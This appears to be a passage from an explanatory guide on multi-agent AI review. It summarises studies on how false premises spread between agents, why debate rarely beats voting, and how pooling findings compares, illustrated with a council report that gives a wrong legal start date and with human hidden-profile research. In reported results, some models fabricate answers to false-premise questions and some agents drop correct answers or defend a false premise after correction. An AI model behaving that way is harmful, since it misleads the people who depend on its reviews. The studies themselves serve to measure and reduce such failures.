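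Nobody told the four reviewers to check the date. How often would a model raise the problem anyway?

*RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations that contained a flawed premise. On average, the models detected 51.5 per cent of the flaws. When they detected one, they could usually locate it and respond sensibly. In a comparison of 400 matched pairs of requests, they objected to 49.45 per cent of the flawed requests and 0.55 per cent of the sound ones, so about 99 per cent of their objections were correct. An objection from these models therefore deserves attention, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the premise is true.

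Song's reviewer found a similar share of errors when asked to look for them, but also raised many more false alarms. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Still, a council might reasonably take an unprompted objection more seriously than one from a list of errors it had requested.

Stronger models don't necessarily do much better. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tested 20 vision-language models in ten-turn conversations, with false premises starting in the fourth turn. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked seventh at correcting them, with a score of 0.588, and GPT-5.4 ranked twelfth, with 0.294. These two models also graded the answers, but the ranking stayed the same when neither graded its own.

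The way a text introduces a falsehood matters too. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) took 25 facts and presented the corresponding falsehoods to a small model, Minerva-7B, in five ways. The model answered wrongly in 18 of 25 cases when the prompt presupposed the falsehood, and in 11 of 100 across the other four framings. In 25 of those 29 errors, the correct answer was still readable in the model's internal activity, so the model apparently had the right information but didn't use it.

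The compliance report also presupposes the wrong date, in phrases such as "before the law starts in October". Instructing the reviewer to list every fact the timetable depends on, with a source for each, would turn the presupposition into an explicit claim. None of these studies tested that instruction, and it won't help if the reviewer would also give October as the start date or looks the date up in the same outdated guidance.

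The choice of model can matter as much as the instructions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found that one model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69.1 per cent of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. That was 42.7 percentage points more than a comparable Gemma model and 56.4 points more than a Llama model. The first model wrongly declined only 0.7 per cent of ordinary questions, so its designers could presumably make it more cautious without losing many good answers.

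### How reliance on an error spreads

If nobody questions the date, the reviewers start to rely on it. Xie and colleagues don't count repeating a claim as adopting it, so a reviewer who writes "the draft gives 1 October, please check" has not adopted the date. The reviewer who recommended the summer holidays has adopted it without mentioning it.

Xie and colleagues model adoption among agents (here, models that work together in different roles) much as epidemiologists model an infection. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim in round *t*, then

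*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) × *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏(1 − β*s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. β is the chance that one colleague who has adopted the claim passes it on in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it again. The first term covers agents that continue to rely on the claim, and the second covers new adopters.

For example, if β is 0.37, a reviewer who reads one colleague's October timetable adopts the date with probability 0.37. With three such colleagues, the probability is 1 − 0.63³, or 0.75. The formula treats the colleagues as independent influences, although all three may have taken the date from the same sentence.

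The average of *s*ᵢ over all the agents is the coverage *S*(*t*), the expected share of agents that have adopted the claim. In the model, a false consensus occurs when *S*(*t*) rises above a chosen threshold τ and stays there for a chosen number of rounds. Xie and colleagues leave the value of τ open, so a "false consensus" could involve anything from a modest minority of agents to nearly all of them. A report can also be wrong without a consensus, because the reviser alone can put October into the text.

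In the model, while few agents have adopted the claim, it spreads if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) of the matrix that records who reads whom. ρ is 4 for five agents who all read each other and 2 for a coordinator who exchanges messages with four workers.

For five agents in a one-way line, ρ is 0, so the condition predicts no spread however large β is. This makes it a poor guide to sequential review, where an error can reach every agent in a single pass, without the feedback between agents that ρ measures. Xie and colleagues call their risk measure a heuristic rather than a calibrated prediction.

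The equation fits the measured spread closely, but the experiment tracked a random codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the codeword. A codeword can't be false, so agents had no reason to remove it, and the estimated δ unsurprisingly never exceeded 0.025. The close fit shows that the equation describes how agents copy text from each other, but it doesn't show how well they resist errors.

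In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues did use a false claim, an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it into the instructions of the agent that started the work and tested six programs that coordinate teams of models. In five of them, every agent had adopted the notice by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2 per cent of agents had. Some of these teams included a reviewer or quality checker.

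In the two programs where a coordinator directs the workers, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent. An error that started with a worker reached only 15.9 per cent of agents in one program and 9.7 per cent in the other.

These figures probably exaggerate the risk from an ordinary mistake, because models learn to follow their instructions and the agents needed outside information to discover that the notice was out of date. When Xie and colleagues put a plainly worded false claim into an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final output. The main exception was MetaGPT, a program that passes work down a line of roles, where the claim reached 46.7 per cent of final outputs on multi-step mathematical problems. A wrong date in the council's original instructions may therefore be much more dangerous than one in a reviewer's note, although the two tests measured different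 outcomes. A wrong date in the draft itself falls somewhere between an instruction and a reviewer's note.

### Blocking a claim before others rely on it

To reduce the spread of errors, Xie and colleagues added a program that checks messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It lets through claims that follow from the record and sends claims that contradict it back to the agent for correction. It passes on all other claims with a warning and keeps them out of the record, unless an outside check confirms them. The fastest setting skips the outside check, while the strictest applies it to every uncertain claim.

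With MetaGPT and plainly worded false claims, about 79 per cent of final outputs were free of the claim without any safeguard (the average over three sets of tasks). This rose to 82.5 per cent when each agent reviewed its own message before sending it, 95.8 per cent with the claim checker on its fastest setting, and 100 per cent on its strictest. Across all the tests, including harder ones with persuasive claims, switching from the fastest setting to the strictest raised the share of clean outputs only from 89 to 94 per cent and used about 2.7 times as much text per usable result.

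In a test where a false claim reached 97.8 per cent of outputs without safeguards, a version of the checker that detected false claims but didn't block them reduced this only to 96.9 per cent. In the council's process, this would be like one reviewer writing "date uncertain" in the margin while the next keeps improving the timetable. It would be better to stop work on the timetable until someone has checked the date.

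Mistakes in the record of confirmed claims can also spread. If it wrongly lists October as the start date, the program will approve every deadline that follows from October and reject the correct date, April, as a contradiction. Xie and colleagues built their own knowledge base for the outside check, and a council would need one that contained the correct start date.

### When one agent starts with a false fact

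Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, ran 226 simulated workplace tasks in software engineering, computer operations and data engineering, and found that agents adopted false statements much less than in Xie and colleagues' study. Each task began with a false statement in one agent's context, and a separate model judged every response by the agents exposed to that statement.

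A response counted as adoption if it used the statement, even partly, as a fact, an assumption or part of a plan. Questioning the statement or reporting that a colleague had said it didn't count. In one borderline case, the false statement was that two programs communicated through port 8080, and an agent asked whether the traffic on that port went both ways. This counted as adoption because the agent took the port for granted. By the same rule, a reviewer who asks whether the October start also applies to schools has adopted the October date. Two people independently labelled 45 responses and agreed on 84.4 per cent of them, so the rule is workable but not always obvious to apply.

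The table shows the average share of responses that adopted the false fact, overall and for three ways of connecting the agents.

| Model | All tasks | Agents in a line | Several agents feeding one | Everyone reads everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 17.7% | 18.5% | 7.1% | 22.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 20.7% | 16.7% | 15.5% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 22.0% | 24.1% | 15.5% | 29.9% |
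| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 55.9% | 25.6% | 49.2% |

For every model except Llama, at least half of the tasks had no responses that adopted the false fact. A false fact in one agent's context therefore doesn't usually spread to the whole team. But in some tasks every response adopted it, so a low average doesn't rule out full adoption in any particular report.

Plausible falsehoods spread more easily. In a separate test with Llama, the adoption rate rose from 40.1 per cent for the least plausible statements to 59.5 per cent for moderately plausible ones and 81.1 per cent for the most plausible. A start date that is wrong by six months would probably belong to the last group.

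How the agents were connected made a statistically significant difference only for Llama, but all four models had their lowest rate when several agents sent their output to one. That arrangement resembles parallel review with an editor who combines the comments. Mazumder and colleagues designed each task for one arrangement, so the differences could partly come from the tasks.

Another, less encouraging explanation is that the agent combining the inputs may drop whatever only one other agent mentions, including some true facts as well as false ones. The same arrangement was the worst at preserving important information, such as a rule about data retention. With GPT 4.1 mini, a marked item got 49.4 per cent of the way to the last agent on average, against 75.9 per cent when the agents worked in a line. Often, one agent had passed the item on and the combining agent left it out. If only one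 of the council's parallel reviewers writes that the law starts in April, the editor needs to check the claim even though no other reviewer made it.

### Correcting a group after four turns

The tests by Xie and colleagues and by Mazumder and colleagues mostly show what happens when an error goes uncorrected. In *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, Arman (2026) gave groups of five agents a false premise, let them discuss it for four turns, and then inserted an authoritative correction. The 31 premises included the claims that eating only lemons cures every cancer and that Napoleon was abnormally short.

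Each group had five copies of the same model. In each of up to ten turns, the agents replied to the same conversation without seeing each other's new replies. A group counted as recovered if, in any turn from the correction onwards, its replies contained at least two expected keywords and a judging model classified the group as having accepted the correction. Arman tested each premise ten times, for 310 conversations per condition.

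In some conditions, the agents received a message saying that they were agreeing too quickly and that each must name a different flaw, blind spot or counterfactual. The message contained no new facts. It appeared either at random or when the agents' replies had become unusually similar. In another condition, each agent had a fixed persona, such as a sceptic or someone who relies on empirical evidence.

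| Condition | gpt-4o-mini recovered | gemini-2.5-flash recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Prompted dissent at random, about 0.9 times per conversation | 52.9% | not tested |
| Prompted dissent at random, slightly more often | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Prompted dissent when replies became too similar | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Fixed personas | 35.8% | not tested |

With gpt-4o-mini, prompting dissent when replies were similar raised recovery by 17.7 percentage points over ordinary discussion. Most of the benefit seems to come from the dissent itself, because timing the prompts this way gained only 4.2 points over prompting at random about as often, and that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.213). Fixed personas lowered recovery by 8.1 points. Wu's AI reviewers covered more of the problems people had noticed when they were given different concerns, but Arman's result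 suggests that a permanent sceptic won't necessarily help a group accept a correction.

Prompting gemini-2.5-flash agents to dissent made no difference. Arman classified the replies that followed a dissent prompt after the correction, using one run of each premise. Of 85 Gemini replies, 94 per cent kept the false premise and changed only the argument for it, while 2 per cent conceded that it was wrong. Of 75 gpt-4o-mini replies, 24 per cent kept the premise and 49 per cent conceded. In the lemon conversations, the Gemini agents disagreed about whether the cure worked through acidity, alkalinity or some other mechanism, but all concluded that lemons cure cancer.

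Reviewers of the compliance report could do the same. If told to disagree, one might argue for a two-month bidding period and another for a four-month one, with both counting back from October. An editor who saw them argue might conclude that the timetable had been properly checked. Asking each reviewer for a reason the start date could be wrong would make it harder to leave that date unquestioned, although Arman tested only the general request for flaws.

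The effect on gpt-4o-mini is less certain than it appears from the headline figure, because a single accepted turn counted as recovery. In a re-scoring of 31 conversations per condition, that rule produced 21 recoveries with prompted dissent and 16 without it. When Arman required acceptance in two consecutive turns, the counts fell to 13 and 12. With a Gemini model as the judge, they were 10 and 7 under the stricter rule. These samples are too small to show how long the recoveries last.

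Arman worked alone. Both models are fairly old and small by current standards, and a newer model might accept the correction much more often. The main judge was also gpt-4o-mini, but the Gemini judge was even stricter with the Gemini groups, so bias against a rival's model can't explain their poor results. One person checked 52 turns without seeing the automatic labels and agreed with the main judge on 80.8 per cent of them.

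The opening prompt encouraged the agents to persist by asking them to elaborate on the premise. Some may have treated the discussion as a game in which lemons cure cancer, and kept playing after the correction. Arman suggests a similar possible explanation for Gemini's behaviour. We therefore can't infer from the results how often these models would defend such a claim to someone who just asked whether it was true. The results are more relevant to a reviewer whose job is to improve the October timetable, because that job also involves taking a premise for granted.

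### Whether the premise becomes harder to correct

Arman's groups often kept a false premise after a correction, but this doesn't show that discussion entrenched it, because the correction always came after four turns. Gemini-2.5-flash recovered only 27 per cent of the time. If it would recover at the same rate after a correction in the first turn, the premise was hard to remove from the start and the discussion made no difference.

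The agents' positions before the correction don't settle this either. Arman scored each group from −3 (strong endorsement of the false premise) to +3 (strong rejection). The Gemini groups were already close to −3 before the correction, so the scale could barely show any further commitment. The gpt-4o-mini groups were near neutral. The gap in recovery between the models may therefore reflect how readily each accepted the premise.

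Xie and colleagues varied the timing of a correction. When they intervened at step 2, the team had produced an average of 1.0 round of erroneous material, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. A late correction therefore leaves more to repair. However, their "consensus inertia" is based on this count, which doesn't measure whether the agents accept the correction.

The results from Mazumder and colleagues are weaker evidence. With GPT 4.1 mini, adoption of the false fact was 9.3 per cent in the simplest tasks (no more than ten turns) and 23.4 per cent in the most complex ones (more than 25). The other three models showed no significant trend, and Llama's rate was highest in the simplest tasks. The complex tasks also had more agents and more requirements, so even the increase for GPT 4.1 mini may have nothing to do with the number of turns. No one corrected the false fact, either.

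One of Arman's results suggests that further discussion doesn't always make correction harder. In the 31 conversations Arman timed, 15 gpt-4o-mini groups recovered in the turn of the correction, both with and without prompted dissent. Only one more recovered later in ordinary discussion, while six more did so with prompted dissent, three to five turns after the correction. Those six groups changed their position even after producing at least 15 further replies. For gemini-2.5-flash, every recovery came in the turn of the correction, even with prompted dissent.

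The evidence that false premises persist is fairly strong, at least for older and smaller models, and there is strong evidence that they take more work to correct over time. The evidence that models become less likely to accept a correction after more rounds is weak, because none of these three experiments measured it directly. An experiment could do so by varying when Arman's groups receive the correction and giving them all the same number of turns to respond. If the recovery rate fell from 60 to 30 per cent as the correction came later, that would be good evidence of entrenchment, whereas a rate of 30 per cent at every point would show only persistence.

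The council can decide when to check the date without waiting for such an experiment. Correcting it before the first round affects two deadlines, while correcting it after the fourth affects seven statements and requires a new plan for the schools.

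## Letting AI reviewers discuss or having them vote separately

Suppose five AI reviewers read the report on the access law. Two correctly identify April as the law's start date, and three accept the draft's incorrect date of October. The council can let the five discuss the date or have them vote without seeing one another's answers. It can also have an officer check every objection.

Researchers call the discussion *multi-agent debate*. In the usual version, each agent answers a question alone, reads the other agents' answers and reasoning, and then answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote on the last answers decides the result. According to *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), Du and colleagues proposed the method in 2023 and reported that it improved factual accuracy and reasoning. Later researchers asked how much of the improvement came from the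 discussion and how much from the vote.

### Why the average belief stays level

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) represents an agent's belief as a set of positive numbers, one for each possible answer. The agent gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After each round, it takes each response it has just read, including its own, and adds one to the number for that answer.

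This works much like drawing balls from an urn. Put in two balls marked April and three marked October. Draw one at random, then return it with another ball of the same kind. With probability 2/5 the ball says April, and April's share rises to 3/6. With probability 3/5 it says October, and April's share falls to 2/6. The expected share of April is

2/5 × 3/6 + 3/5 × 2/6 = 2/5,

which is still 40 per cent. Mathematicians call a quantity a *martingale* if its expected next value always equals its present value. However many balls someone draws, the expected share stays at 40 per cent. Single runs do drift, and if the drawing went on for ever, April would end up with more than half the balls in 5/16 of them, or 31 per cent.

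The result holds only if an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Copies of one AI model that all read one another meet this condition. The mathematical model also gives every message the same weight, so a reviewer who quotes the law has the same effect as one who guesses.

A vote, by contrast, amplifies whichever answer is more common. With two reviewers for April and three for October, it returns October. If each reviewer independently has a 40 per cent chance of choosing April, a majority chooses April 32 per cent of the time with five reviewers and only 15 per cent with 25. If the chance is 60 per cent, those figures become 68 and 85 per cent. Choi and colleagues prove that large votes are reliable, but they assume that the right answer is the one reviewers are most likely to choose. When most reviewers share an error, that assumption fails, and adding reviewers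 makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

### Debate against voting on test questions

Choi and colleagues compared the methods on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a small model. The table shows the average accuracy of each method. In the debates it covers, every copy read all the others' answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
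| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Qwen's gap between voting and two rounds of debate comes entirely from one set of arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99 per cent and the debate 76. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2 and the debate 73.4. Without the arithmetic, Llama's vote still leads by 69.7 to 67.2. So these results are good evidence that debate adds little to a vote, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

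The agents' average individual accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the urn model predicts. A vote taken after the debate can still be less accurate than one taken before it, because the agents' answers become more alike. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula for the effective number of correlated forecasters also applies to correlated votes.

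*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of independence in three small models, including the Llama model that Choi and colleagues had used. In a control condition, three copies of a model reconsidered each question for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses. For two of the models, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers. The third model's gain was smaller and could be due to chance. But all three debating agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than the agents in the control did. Together, the three debating agents provided little more than one independent opinion.

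Discussion can make a unanimous verdict less reliable. If three independent reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, they are right in 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or 93 per cent, of the cases where they all agree. If discussion leads them all to adopt one reviewer's answer, they are right only 70 per cent of the time.

Batra and colleagues also interrupted agents that were about to change their answers. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4 per cent of the agents in a debate already gave the new answer before writing any reasoning, against 22.3 per cent in the control. The explanation an agent then writes may therefore justify a decision it has already made. An editor shouldn't assume that a well-argued change of mind resulted from the argument given.

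### When discussion improves the answers

April's expected share of the urn stays at 40 per cent because every answer counts equally. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that the expected belief in the right answer rises if confident answers count for more and reviewers who are right tend to be more confident. Suppose the April reviewers are more confident, so that drawing an April ball adds two more instead of one. April's expected share rises to 2/5 × 4/7 + 3/5 × 2/6, or 43 per cent. If the October reviewers are more confident instead, it falls to 37 per cent.

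Models often express high confidence in wrong answers, so Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to give more accurate confidence scores and to use one another's. Debate between the trained agents beat an ordinary vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 6.2 points. Confidence scores seem less useful without such training. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) found that letting agents see one another's self-reported confidence brought only limited gains on logic puzzles. Even scores that are accurate across thousands of questions could mislead the council, because the reviewers may be most confident in October if they all learned that date from the same outdated guidance.

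Zhu and colleagues also tried starting the debate with more varied answers. They drew ten answers from the model and kept five, chosen to include as many different ones as possible. This raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79 to 91 per cent for Qwen and from 74 to 90 per cent for Llama. In the urn model, this changes the starting answers but not how debate updates them, so debating still leaves the expected share of the right answer unchanged. The debates that began this way beat a vote in 11 of 16 comparisons. In ordinary debates, the variety of the first answers had almost no correlation with the benefit of debating (0.07 and 0.02). Variety still matters when reviewers share an error, because in the urn model a right answer that none of them starts with can never appear later.

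Liu and colleagues add a step in which each agent forms its own judgement of what it has read. In the urn, the agent chooses an extra ball to add after each draw. If it picks April 60 per cent of the time, April's expected share rises from 40 per cent to (2 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 7, or 43 per cent. The share stays at 40 per cent if the agent picks April 40 per cent of the time, and falls if it picks April less often. The gain shrinks with each round because one ball changes the share less as the urn fills.

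To improve this judgement, Liu and colleagues trained models on pairs of solutions to mathematical problems, often with conflicting answers, and rewarded them for a correct final answer. They report that the training improved debate on mathematical tests. The method may help much less with a false premise about the outside world, such as a wrong start date for a law, because a model can't find the correct date by rereading a timetable the way it can find a mistake in a calculation by working through it again.

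In a rival theory, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that discussion can beat a vote if at least one initial answer is a "correct seed", meaning it fits the truth better than any alternative. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that both theories are right under different conditions. Discussion neither helps nor hurts on average when the agents are alike and all read one another, but it corrects errors when a good answer is present and the other agents give it extra weight.

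Yoa and colleagues therefore have one agent, the leader, answer alone. The leader consults other agents, one at a time, only if the probabilities it assigned to its own words show that it was unsure. Under their assumptions, the gain in accuracy over the leader alone is at least

P(leader is unsure) × P(a consulted agent has the right answer, given that the leader is unsure) × improvement from reading it.

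For example, if these are 30 per cent, 50 per cent and 20 percentage points, the gain is at least three percentage points. The system uses only about 1.3 times as much text as a single agent. But a confident shared error is the worst case for this design. A leader that gives October with high confidence never consults another agent, and if every agent it might consult also gives October, the middle term is zero.

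### Agents that give up right answers

Debate is sometimes less accurate than a vote without it. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten three-agent combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B on three sets of questions, comparing a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. The largest fall was from 40 to 28 per cent, for one Llama and two Mistral agents on a test of general knowledge. On school mathematics, debate helped six of the ten groups. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

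Agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. In the urn model the two kinds of switch would balance on average, so the debates in this experiment systematically moved agents towards error. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this didn't significantly reduce the harmful switches and in many cases increased them.

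He and colleagues cite a starker figure, that weak models correct only 3.6 per cent of their biases in debate. The figure comes from Wu, Li and Li's logic puzzles, in which agents work out which characters always lie, always tell the truth or may do either. One weak model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, corrected itself 3.6 per cent of the time in one team when the consensus was wrong. Stronger models did so 30.0 and 34.4 per cent of the time. The result therefore supports only the narrower claim that a weak reasoner rarely corrects itself on a hard puzzle when the consensus is wrong.

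### When to side with the minority

If debate and voting can both suppress a right answer, the council might want a rule for overturning the majority. He et al. looked for one in debates between GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. After two rounds, the agents were split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those, or 25.5 per cent.

| Rule for split decisions | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities overturned |
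|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 |
| Let GPT-4o read the debate and decide | 70 | 94 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 |

Minority Sentinel is a small statistical classifier that uses 22 features of the debate to decide whether to overturn the majority. The most useful features measure how much support each side's reasoning received from the other agents. If a lone dissenter's arguments receive nearly as much support as the majority's, the majority is less trustworthy. The classifier worked best on mathematics, where it overturned 11 majorities and was right every time.

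Overall, it raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points. That figure is probably too high, because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each set of questions using the same predictions they then scored. With one cut-off for all the sets, the gain was 1.08 points.

No such rule can correct an error that all three agents share. The majority was wrong on 25.7 per cent of all questions, and even a perfect choice between the two sides would have left 15.7 per cent wrong. So in about three fifths of the majority's errors, none of the agents ended the debate with the right answer.

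### Pooling findings from a document

In all these experiments, agents had to give one answer to each question, so their answers competed. Document reviewers instead list possible errors, and one reviewer's finding doesn't rule out another's. In Choi and colleagues' closest test to document review, agents debated summaries of 30 news articles. The summaries' word overlap with reference summaries barely changed over three rounds, but overlap doesn't measure whether a summary is true. The agents also had no simple way to vote, because there was no fixed set of answers to count.

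Pooling keeps a finding if any reviewer reports it, while voting keeps it only if enough reviewers do. Suppose three reviewers work independently and are equally likely to report a particular problem.

| Chance that one reviewer reports it | Pooling keeps it | A two-out-of-three vote keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93.6% | 64.8% |
| 40% | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The vote is more likely than a single reviewer to report a problem only if each reviewer would report it more than half the time, whether the problem is real or a false positive. The vote therefore removes real errors that few reviewers notice as effectively as it removes rare false alarms. This is why Song's two-out-of-three rule could improve F1 while losing real findings.

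An officer who can check a finding doesn't need to choose between these losses. If one reviewer writes that the law starts in April, the officer can settle the question by reading the law, even if the other four disagree. Choi and colleagues tested an artificial version of this, in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. With Qwen, accuracy after five rounds was about 83 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the vote. Applying that rule requires already knowing the right answer, but looking up a disputed date has the same effect.

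Pooling findings adds to the time needed for checking. The council can use the number of reviewers who reported each finding to help order the list, but not to delete anything. A false premise reported by only one reviewer should still go near the top, because so much of the report depends on that premise, while a comma error reported by one reviewer can be checked later.

Some comments can't be checked against a source, such as a complaint that the report is too long or its tone too cautious. Voting makes more sense for these, provided the reviewers are right more often than wrong. Discussion can also help clarify a vague finding, as when a reviewer explains which deadline it flagged as impossible. But the council should collect the written findings before the reviewers read one another's, and keep any that a reviewer later withdraws.

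### If most reviewers share the error

Now suppose that only one of the five reviewers knows that the law starts in April. October wins a vote by four to one. In a discussion with equal weights, April's expected share stays at 20 per cent, and in the urn model it would end up above half in only one run out of 16. Real agents may do worse, since those in Wynn and colleagues' groups were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Prompting the reviewers to dissent might help, but it helped only one of Arman's two models.

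Pooling is the best choice here because the reviewer that has the correct date can add "1 April" to the officer's list even if the other four don't agree. If all five have the date as October, the list won't mention it, and a vote or a discussion is unlikely to catch the error either.

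## How AI review compares with human group deliberation

A committee of council officers could easily overlook the fact that the access law starts in April if only one member knows it. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the 1980s, and researchers have recently given AI models some of the same tasks.

### Facts that only one member knows

For *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. Every member read all of this information in 18 groups, but in the other 38, each member read all four of A's bad points and only two of the good ones, and no two members had the same pair. These groups could still have put together all eight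 good points by talking, and the instructions warned them that members might have different information.

In a task like this, called a *hidden profile*, the facts that everyone holds favour a wrong answer, and the facts that only single members hold reveal the right one. Candidate A won in 83 per cent of the groups with full information and 18 per cent of those with split information. Discussion tended to strengthen the mistake. Where the split consistently favoured B, support for B rose from 61 per cent of members before the discussion to 75 per cent afterwards.

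One reason is that a fact has more chances to come up if more people know it. If each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 per cent, chance of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. Members also tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 later studies found the same pattern. According to the summary in *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), groups discussed far more shared than unshared information, and were much less likely to find the right answer with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three choose between two professors. The groups talked more about shared information, but only the amount of unshared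 information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

### When groups enlarge a bias

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) concluded in *Bias in Judgment* that whether groups are more biased than individuals depends on the size of the group, the strength and type of the bias, and above all how the group turns its members' opinions into a decision.

A majority vote can amplify or reduce a bias that the voters share. Suppose a newspaper story that jurors should ignore raises each juror's chance of voting guilty from 45 to 55 per cent. With five independent jurors, the chance of a guilty majority rises from 41 to 59 per cent, so the jury is more biased than its members. If the evidence is much stronger and the story raises each juror's chance from 85 to 95 per cent, the chance of a guilty majority rises only from 97.3 to 99.9 per cent. *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999) uses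 this reasoning to argue that an earlier finding that juries are less biased than jurors should hold only in relatively extreme cases.

Groups can decide in ways other than by majority. The table gives the chance that a group of four reaches the right answer, assuming the members start with independent opinions.

| What the group needs | Each member is right 30% of the time | Each member is right 70% of the time |
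|---|---|---|
| One member with the right answer | 76% | 99% |
| Two members with the right answer | 35% | 92% |
| A majority, with a coin toss to settle ties | 22% | 78% |

One member can be enough if the answer is *demonstrable*, meaning that the member can show the others why it is right. *Group deliberation* contrasts such tasks with judgements, such as forecasts, that nobody can prove. Stasser and Titus deliberately chose a judgement task. Seven of their groups picked A despite having split information, and all seven began with at least two members who favoured A. This fits the second row better than the first.

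An officer can demonstrate the start date of the access law by bringing a copy of the law to the meeting. Without a copy, the other officers can only weigh that officer's memory against their own. Whether the town should build a second school remains partly a matter of judgement even when everyone has the right figures.

Groups can also exaggerate their members' reasoning mistakes. People estimating a probability often neglect the base rate, which is how common something is in general. *Accentuation of information processes and biases in group judgments* reports that when individual members neglected the base rate, groups neglected it even more. An officer who forecasts pupil numbers from one new housing estate, ignoring how rarely such estates fill a school, may therefore get little help from colleagues who reason the same way.

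### Estimates that move closer together

People can influence one another even without discussion. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested 144 people on simple estimation tasks. Under mild social influence, the estimates became less varied without the group's error shrinking, the truth lay closer to the edge of their range, and people became more confident without becoming more accurate.

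Suppose the existing school will have 650 pupils in ten years, and five officers estimate 620, 700, 780, 860 and 940. After seeing one another's figures, they revise these to 740, 760, 780, 800 and 820. The average is 780 both times, much as the average belief stays the same in the urn model of AI debate. But the council could have seen from the first estimates that 650 was possible, while the second set makes 780 look fairly certain.

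*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people in a crowd with a shared bias move towards the more common values after learning what others think. Their estimates then cluster more tightly around the wrong figure, and the crowd seems to agree. This is probably the closest human parallel to an error that all the AI reviewers share.

Social influence doesn't always make group estimates worse. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced an earlier experiment in a mathematical model and argued that the effect depends on how varied and accurate the initial estimates are. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect depends on the initial estimates together with how centralised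 the network is, meaning how much a few people influence everyone else.

### People and AI models on the same tasks

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a set of hidden-profile tasks, to compare teams of models with human groups. In one task, four village leaders must choose whether to evacuate over a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or up to North Hill. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes the hill look like a poor choice.

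Each leader also knows one other fact. The river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, but no single fact rules out either one.

The human part of the study had 96 people in 24 groups of four, with eight groups for each of three tasks. They voted privately, chatted for 15 minutes and voted again. Teams of GPT-4.1 agents did the same three tasks. The table shows the share of members who chose the right answer, and how much of the gap between no discussion and full information the discussion closed:

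share of gap recovered = (after − before) / (full information − before).

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With full information | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |

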